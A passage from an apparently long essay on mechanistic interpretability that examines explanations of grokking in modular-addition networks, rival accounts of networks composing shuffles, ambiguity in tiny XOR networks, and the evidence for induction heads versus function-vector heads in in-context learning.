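| Keep only the terms for the sum, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, in those formulas | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

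Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The algorithm predicts these results, and they would be hard to explain if the network were adding in some unrelated way.

Several of the simplified versions did better than the real network, so the network must contain some activity that the algorithm leaves out and that slightly interferes with the right answers. We can explain how the network adds without describing this interference, but we would need to include it to account for the logits exactly.

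Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks. Four more with the same design but different random starting weights each learned three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. All their networks that generalised after training with weight decay, including some with two layers or a different modulus, used some version of the algorithm. But the fit was worse in a network trained on 80% of the questions. The sum of cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits, although it answered more than 99.95% of questions correctly. The claim of full understanding is therefore much stronger for the main network than for this one.

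### Why the network generalised so late

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for early traces of it in copies of the network saved during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the network's visible performance stays flat and then jumps. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls once the new algorithm starts to work, even if memorised answers still dominate the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions after the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive the removal, so a rising excluded loss means the network has begun to depend on the algorithm.

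The network memorised the answers during its first 1,400 passes through the training questions. Its performance on both the training and the test questions then hardly changed until about pass 9,400. But excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall during this period, so the network was already building the algorithm alongside its memorised answers. The test loss dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network discarded those answers, well after it had formed the algorithm.

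Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay. The algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised table needs, so weight decay favours it. In line with this, their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Grokking also depended on a shortage of data. A network trained on 60% or more of the questions generalised straight away, presumably because memorising a larger table takes larger weights, while the algorithm's weights can stay the same size.

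*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also reports that a later theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed. In one of them, "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability. Delayed generalisation also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

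These results remove some, but not all, of what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity. They explain a striking event in training that had seemed to happen without warning. But both progress measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. They also admit that they cannot predict when a network will generalise.

Researchers have also found it harder to explain why training produces waves. *Why Do You Grok?* addresses the delay in generalisation by proving that, early in training, a broad class of models cannot generalise on modular addition without seeing a fixed fraction of all the questions. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues describe a kind of lottery inside each neuron of a simpler network. Every frequency is present at the start, and the one with the best combination of initial strength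 and alignment grows fastest until it dominates. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency. Later in 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, still called the selection mechanism unclear and proposed an explanation based on the statistics of the training data.

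None of this counts against the explanation of the finished network. Like Søgaard's two identical networks, it computes what it does whatever its history.

### How the MLP multiplies

The account of the finished network also had gaps. Seventy-nine neurons did not fit the formulas well. Nanda and colleagues ignored the route by which information bypasses the MLP because cutting it left accuracy unchanged, although it at least tripled the tiny initial loss. Looking back on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda called the model "rigorous and successfully reverse-engineered" but added that it had "some details we didn't fully understand".

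The most important missing detail was how the network computed the products in step 2, where Nanda and colleagues had shown only that the right ones came out of the MLP layer. The identities require the network to multiply $\cos(wa)$ by $\cos(wb)$, but an MLP neuron can only add up weighted inputs and cut off negative values. Attention can multiply, because a head's attention weights scale whatever it copies. However, the two heads that computed products each handled a single frequency, 35 for one and 52 for the other. The products at the remaining three frequencies presumably came from the MLP.

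In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues supplied an explanation, though for a slightly different network. Theirs adds modulo 59, and its attention heads always give *a* and *b* equal weight, which leads to a variant of the algorithm known as "pizza" (the original is the "clock"). Averaging two points on a circle gives a point in the direction halfway between them:

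$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\big) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

The same holds for the sines. The MLP therefore receives the angle $w(a+b)/2$, half of what it needs, and has to double it.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a phase φ, a fixed angle of its own. It adds φ to the half-angle, takes the cosine and cuts off any negative value, an operation written ReLU. The result scales a wave that the neuron adds to the logits, and the phase of this wave is twice the neuron's own, 2φ. At each frequency the phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral with an exact solution:

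$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score from step 3, apart from the constant. The layer works like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. No single neuron multiplies *a*'s wave by *b*'s, but together the neurons produce the result that multiplying would have given.

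The method works with few rectangles. If all the angles on the left are zero except φ, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785 and sixteen would give 0.693. The real network had 512 neurons for four main frequencies, and Yip and colleagues measured an error of 3% to 5%.

They did not want to rely on that measurement alone, because running a layer on every input shows nothing about how it works. So they used the integral to calculate an upper limit on the error from the weights, without running the inputs. The limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This is well above the true error, and it leaves out some minor terms. They attribute the difference to their own incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. But they could not have calculated a useful limit this way without an explanation of the layer.

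According to the integral, the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ should weaken the signal whenever *a* and *b* lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, yet the network's logits fitted a formula without that factor better than one with it. Yip and colleagues traced this to the fact that most neurons also carry a weaker wave, at twice the main frequency, that strengthens the right answer in just those cases.

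To test how general the explanation is, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had a mismatch. In 78 of the 100, the doubled phase was clear at every key frequency. They conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained models. That seems fair, but a sizeable minority of the networks fit the account only partly or have not been explained.

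He and colleagues got further by simplifying more. Their network has no attention at all, adds modulo 23 and trains on every question. They claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of it, and proved that under idealised conditions, with squaring in place of ReLU and perfectly balanced phases, the logit for *c* is proportional to

$$-1 + \tfrac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \tfrac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \tfrac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b]$$

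where *p* is the modulus, the equalities hold modulo *p*, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is not. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, such a network would put its highest peak at 1 and lower, false peaks at 6 and 3.

The analysis also explains the results of a strange experiment. He and colleagues took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the ReLU with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with *x* or *x*³. ReLU is the sum of half of *x* and half of its absolute value, and the *x* halves cancel out across the neurons, so only the symmetrical part affects the output. Someone who knew only that the network added correctly would have had no reason to expect these results.

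Premise 1 is therefore most secure for networks even simpler than the one that made the case famous. If knowing "all" the relevant elements means accounting for the last few per cent of variance, nobody has done so for any of these networks. But the standard that makes the dispute interesting requires researchers to describe the procedure and predict both the outputs on new inputs and the effects of changing a component, and they can now do all of this. If the explanation is correct, it also refutes Duede's argument about algorithms that networks develop in training.

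### What made the network solvable

The researchers could run the network on all 12,769 possible inputs and compare every one of its 1.4 million logits with the formula, so there was no untested input on which a different mechanism might take over. Nobody can test a language model this completely. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of just twenty tokens, and any test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

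The researchers also understood the task beforehand. Modular addition has a one-line definition, and mathematicians have long known that waves are the natural way to describe cyclic patterns. The weights looked like noise until a Fourier transform reduced them to a few spikes, which the researchers recognised because they knew the trigonometry. There is no comparable theory of what text should follow a given sentence. If a network used mathematics that nobody had yet worked out, the same experiments might reveal a regular pattern but not what it was for.

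The network was also easier to understand because its solution was simple. It was trained on a single task, and weight decay removed most of what did not contribute to that task. Other networks of similar size may be much harder to summarise. Power and colleagues trained transformers on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, and the networks did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. They had in effect memorised the entries. A researcher who examined one of them would probably find no neat formula, and the shortest accurate description of what it does might be nearly as long as the table.

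Even with these advantages, the work was slow. Nanda and colleagues report significant manual effort for a single algorithmic task. They say it is unclear whether such methods will scale to large models, or even whether everything those models do has an explanation people can understand. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools before it has any practical use.

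## When two explanations fit the same network

An explanation can predict every output of a network and still misdescribe how the network produces them. Such an explanation doesn't satisfy Premise 2, which requires explanations to be correct. Small networks trained on arithmetic are a good test of the premise because researchers have found that these networks can do the same sum in more than one way.

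### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention heads that always weighted the two numbers equally. Both placed the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly. The network with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm, while the one with fixed attention used the pizza algorithm, which relies on the point halfway between the two numbers' positions.

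For example, on a clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 11 + 7 all make 6. The midpoint between 1 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 4 both lie in the direction of 3, while the midpoint between 11 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. Every pair that makes 6 has its midpoint on this line from 3 to 9, and every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints all fall at the centre, where the lines cross.

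To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues looked for points on which their predictions differ. The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings before it does anything else, so a slight change to the embedding of *a* should affect the logits in the same way as a slight change to the embedding of *b*. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the effects should usually differ. On a measure where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the other 33%. The logits should differ too:

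$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, and only the network with fixed attention was less confident about such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced that network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula still explained 75%, and a researcher who did not know about the pizza algorithm might have attributed the other 25% to noise.

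(This is compatible with Yip and colleagues' finding that a whole pizza network fits better *without* the extra factor, because reducing the embeddings to one circle removes the weaker wave that makes up for it.)

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and some may have used both. Many used neither in a recognisable form. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% arranged the numbers on clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some of the others may have come close. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later work.

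The two networks used different algorithms, and experiments on their internals could tell them apart, so none of this shows that one network has two equally good explanations. But it is a problem for premise 3, because a small change in design was enough to make an explanation of one network false of another.

### Two complete explanations of shuffling

A more serious disagreement concerns networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and these shuffles form the group $S_5$. Given two of them, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Modular addition is the same kind of task on a simpler group.

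In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The clock algorithm would be a special case in which the matrices are rotations. They found that two standard families of matrices accounted for almost all the embeddings. Scores calculated from these families explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the network's test loss fell by 70% when only these scores remained.

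In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers, 1 or −1. On their account, the network works by elimination. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to position 3, for example, card 1 ends up in position 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card in position 3 to position 5. A neuron can check this by subtraction. Suppose the five positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the position where the first shuffle puts card 1 and subtracts the value of the position whose card the second shuffle moves to position 5. If the result is zero, card 1 ends up in position 5. If the result is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that would put card 1 there.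 Other neurons rule out other placements until one shuffle is left.

A set of shuffles that all move card 1 to the same position is an example of a coset. Stander and colleagues found that the great majority of neurons took almost the same value for every shuffle in a coset. They then altered 128 networks in ways that should matter if this account is right:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
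|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two shuffles | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

These results fit the coset account but are weaker evidence for it than they seem. He and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in their network for addition modulo 23, and it also kept perfect accuracy. That network cannot have used cosets in this way, because addition modulo a prime has only trivial cosets.

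Both teams claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the network, and both supported their claims with ablations. They disagreed about whether the neurons multiply matrices, so they could not both be right. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), both teams described individual neurons correctly, but neither worked out how the neurons combine. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew did not fit the coset account, the results went in the same direction as Stander's.

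Their own account starts from five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The matrix for a shuffle rearranges these vectors exactly as the shuffle rearranges the cards. For shuffles *x* and *y*, each neuron adds the following to the logit of answer *z*:

$$-\,b^\top \rho(z)\, b' \;\cdot\; \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\, b^\top \rho(x)\, a \;-\; a^\top \rho(y)\, b' \,\big]$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for *x*. Each neuron has its own pair of vectors, *b* and *b′*, chosen from the five, and all the neurons in the circuit share the direction *a*. A shuffle can only turn one of the five vectors into another, so each term inside the brackets takes at most five values, one per coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. The numbers all come from a single family of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, but the neuron subtracts one term from the other and never multiplies $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$.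 The terms cancel if the combined shuffle carries *b′* to *b*. Otherwise the neuron may fire, and when it does, it counts most heavily against answers that carry *b′* to *b*.

This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one.

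### Explanations that shorten a proof

Interventions had supported the wrong account before, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every input proves exactly how accurate it is, but this proof is long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to skip most of that work and still guarantee a minimum accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof and a guaranteed minimum closer to the true accuracy.

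Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers. They found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But a shorter proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation doesn't account for small irregularities in the weights, and these allowances add up to a looser bound. They regard this as a key obstacle.

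For the shuffling task, the proof works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its best wrong score. Because the idealised network treats all pairs of shuffles symmetrically, one run is enough.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3. The real network must get all of these right.

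A false explanation cannot inflate the guarantee, because the real network would differ too much from the idealised one in step 3.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof based on their account took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the failures had visible causes, such as missing neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without the known defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks.

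A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof is only weak evidence against one, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They may have made needlessly pessimistic choices when turning the informal coset account into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together, whereas ablation cannot measure simplicity. Even so, a short proof of a tight bound does not rule out a different explanation that would give an equally short proof.

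### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every rival explanation for a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to do so. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. For this, the team tried every subnetwork on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to read their neurons as logic gates. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm, such as "either input, but not both", and look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. The exchange test checks this correspondence. It is a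 form of activation patching in which the researcher also makes the same change to the corresponding step of the algorithm and checks that the two outputs still agree.

Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Many different circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms in the XOR network, and both passed the exchange test perfectly, each at several places.

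XOR has only four possible inputs, so a neuron takes at most four values, and it is easy to fit a logic gate to four values. A richer task would rule out more interpretations, although a larger network would also offer more candidates. Some of the rival explanations are also compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with spare capacity may well contain two subnetworks that could each do the job. Similarly, a plane that can fly on either of its two engines may have both running. Showing that a circuit is sufficient by itself therefore does not show that it is *the* mechanism.

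The result for algorithms is harder to explain away. The exchange test is meant to identify which algorithm a network uses, but two different algorithms scored perfectly on it. So an explanation supported only by such tests does not yet satisfy premise 2. The explanation of modular addition has more support because it also accounts for the weights.

Méloux and colleagues consider giving up the requirement that an explanation be unique and asking only that it help people predict or control a network. That may be enough for an engineer, but the optimist needs to show that somebody *knows* how the network works.

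### Explanations at different levels

Another reply, a philosophical one, is that several explanations of the same thing can all be true. Williams and colleagues observe that biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real mechanism. One explanation can treat the firing of a brain cell as a single step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of many ion channels.

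McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) offer a higher-level explanation of this sort in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By the theorem, we can identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number in the range belongs to both cosets.

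A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. But a neuron that follows a wave is active only for numbers on one stretch of its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Several waves of different frequencies together leave only one answer. They prove that a modest number *m* of randomly chosen frequencies is enough, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

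where *n* is the modulus and $\rho$ is the required probability that the right answer beats every wrong one by a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum score. For *n* = 113, an even chance and a margin of one tenth, the formula gives four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five.

McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers and could usually replace neurons with simple waves without lowering accuracy, though the later layers of transformers needed additional terms. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. These results are good evidence that the waves are widespread. The claim about approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because any neuron that follows a single wave is active on an approximate coset almost by definition. It is unclear whether the account covers all the networks that Zhong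 and colleagues set aside as non-circular.

Even if McCracken and colleagues are right, clock and pizza networks still differ. Someone who knew only the abstract algorithm could estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a new modulus, but could not predict which networks would struggle with opposite numbers. The two levels of explanation are compatible because they explain different things.

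But this reply does not cover every case. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and level of explanation fixed, so their rival algorithms cannot be reconciled by saying that they describe the network at different levels. Whether the shuffling network multiplies matrices is also a question about one level, and it has one answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define what would make an explanation the right one. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs. The clock account of a pizza network would be behaviourally faithful, since it gives the right sums, but not explanatorily faithful. They believe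 that a network's own learned structures make up an ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers are trying to extract. They argue that this ideal explanation is unique.

The distinction is useful, and premise 2 requires the stronger kind of faithfulness. But researchers can compare a step in an explanation with a network's activations only after deciding which activations correspond to that step. Méloux and colleagues found several perfect ways to match them in a network with six hidden neurons. The definition therefore gives researchers a goal, but not a test that only one explanation can pass.

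Two explanations of the same network cast doubt on a claim to understand it if they disagree about what it computes at the same level of description and no experiment has decided between them. The shuffling dispute was like this, and if Wu and colleagues are right, both earlier claims of a complete explanation were premature. Their own explanation is well supported for about half of the networks they tested. Nobody has proposed a comparable rival for Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their modular addition network. Yip and colleagues explained how an MLP can do the work of multiplication, and McCracken and colleagues described a broader pattern, but both kept the circles and the handful of frequencies. The original account was incomplete but, as far as anyone can tell, correct, so premise 2 holds for that network. The errors about shuffling were discovered because a second team studied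 the same task independently, and an explanation that only one team has examined deserves less confidence.

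## A mechanism found in small models and looked for in large ones: induction heads

Premise 3 is that methods and mechanisms carry over from the solved cases to large models. Its best-known test concerns induction heads, such as the one that copies "Sally" in the aunt passage. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in toy models with two layers and no MLPs, and other researchers have since looked for them in models with billions of weights.

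### How an induction head copies

If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. As in the aunt passage, a previous-token head in the first layer records at B's position that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer finds that record, attends to B and copies B. If no record matches, the induction head attends to the start of the text and does nothing.

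Once the model has produced B, the same steps lead it to whatever followed B the first time, so an induction head can repeat whole passages. This works whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues gave their model random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

The mechanism needs two layers because a head's attention depends only on the streams at two positions. The score that position *i* gives to position *j* is

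$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weights and $W_K x_j$ is known as the key. In the first layer, the stream $x_j$ holds only token *j* itself, so the score cannot depend on the token before it. By the second layer, the previous-token head has added $W_O W_V e_{j-1}$ to the stream, where $e_{j-1}$ is the embedding of the preceding token. The score then includes the term

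$$(W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K W_O W_V\, e_{j-1})$$

and training can make this term large whenever tokens *i* and *j* − 1 are the same. One-layer models have to copy more crudely. In the one that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads made earlier tokens more likely to recur, but they relied on which words usually follow which, and not on what had followed the current word in this text.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

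To find the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the two-layer model's matrices into separate paths and measured how strongly each second-layer head used each first-layer head's output. Most second-layer heads used almost none of this output. Where the others attended depended on a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

A strong connection between two heads could serve many purposes, so the team also checked what these connections did. A matrix that turns tokens into logits has a positive eigenvalue when some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. Mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The team tested the matrix in the attention score for matching in the same way. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both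 tests. Elhage and colleagues concede that this does not quite prove copying, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it receives.

They later found a software bug that had hidden some of the connections. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they could match on more than one preceding word. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a similar result in a comment on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the follow-up paper by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). Scherlis replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. But even in a two-layer model, the standard, simple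 induction rule preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and matching on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%.

Researchers have also partly explained how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training can move its weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the input's length.

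### From two layers to forty

Olsson and colleagues proposed, much more ambitiously, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning means using the text in the prompt to make better predictions, without any change to the weights. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer toy models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

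"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behaviour, because researchers could not yet read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Every model studied with more than one layer developed such heads.

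The heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in what Olsson and colleagues call a phase change. During the same period, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. The models also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

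Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence and graded each one by type of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
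| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism could do more general tasks | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones on the same measures | None | None | Analogy |
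| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads account for *some* in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs. It grades the evidence in large models as medium, correlational and mechanistic.

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, replacing $k_j$ with $\sigma(\alpha)k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))k_{j-1}$, where training sets the proportion $\sigma(\alpha)$. This supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training.

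The ablations are stronger evidence. They showed that in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. But the team didn't run ablations on the large models, because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model.

For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on individual examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the label depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same categories. Both count as induction heads by the behavioural definition, although the translating head scored only 0.20 for copying, against 0.89 for a head that copied literally. The examples show that induction heads can do more than repeat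 text, but they do not show how much of in-context learning these heads explain.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged the main rival explanation, that the phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which would produce other mechanisms as well as induction heads. Large models have more heads, and so more room for these other mechanisms. Quanta Magazine (2022) was less cautious and reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale transformers.

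The in-context learning score was already open to doubt because, after the phase change, it was roughly the same for every model, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. A two-layer model surely doesn't learn from a prompt as well as one thousands of times its size. The large models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score can't detect because it compares the 50th token with the 500th.

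### Repeating text and learning a task

People usually use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Literal copying cannot produce this answer, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads or on function-vector heads, which two other teams had discovered at about the same time. A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the stream can make a model do the task without useful examples. To find the heads that supply it, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then gave the model prompts with the example answers shuffled, inserted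 that head's average output, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

In seven of twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. Still, the function-vector heads tended to have higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. This makes simple ablations misleading, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that supply function vectors.

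Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed up to 20% of the heads, with and without sparing the overlap, and tested the models on 19 tasks. When they ignored the overlap, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

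The results reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on this measure, although their lead shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think that earlier studies, including one of a model with 66 billion parameters, overstated the importance of induction heads because they used this measure or failed to control for the overlap between the two kinds of head.

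*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three more models and helps to explain it. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off early in a text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A measure that compares a late token with an early one will therefore mainly reflect the effect of induction heads. A model that had gained layers during training and one that reused its layers both depended more on induction heads than the standard model did, so a head's importance in one design may not predict its importance in another.

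The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. However, they used separate tasks to choose and test the heads, and the difference in damage is too consistent to dismiss.

Some evidence still favours a larger role for induction. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads with the strongest induction-like attention substantially reduced in-context learning in SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text. But some of those heads may also supply function vectors, the same overlap that misled earlier researchers.

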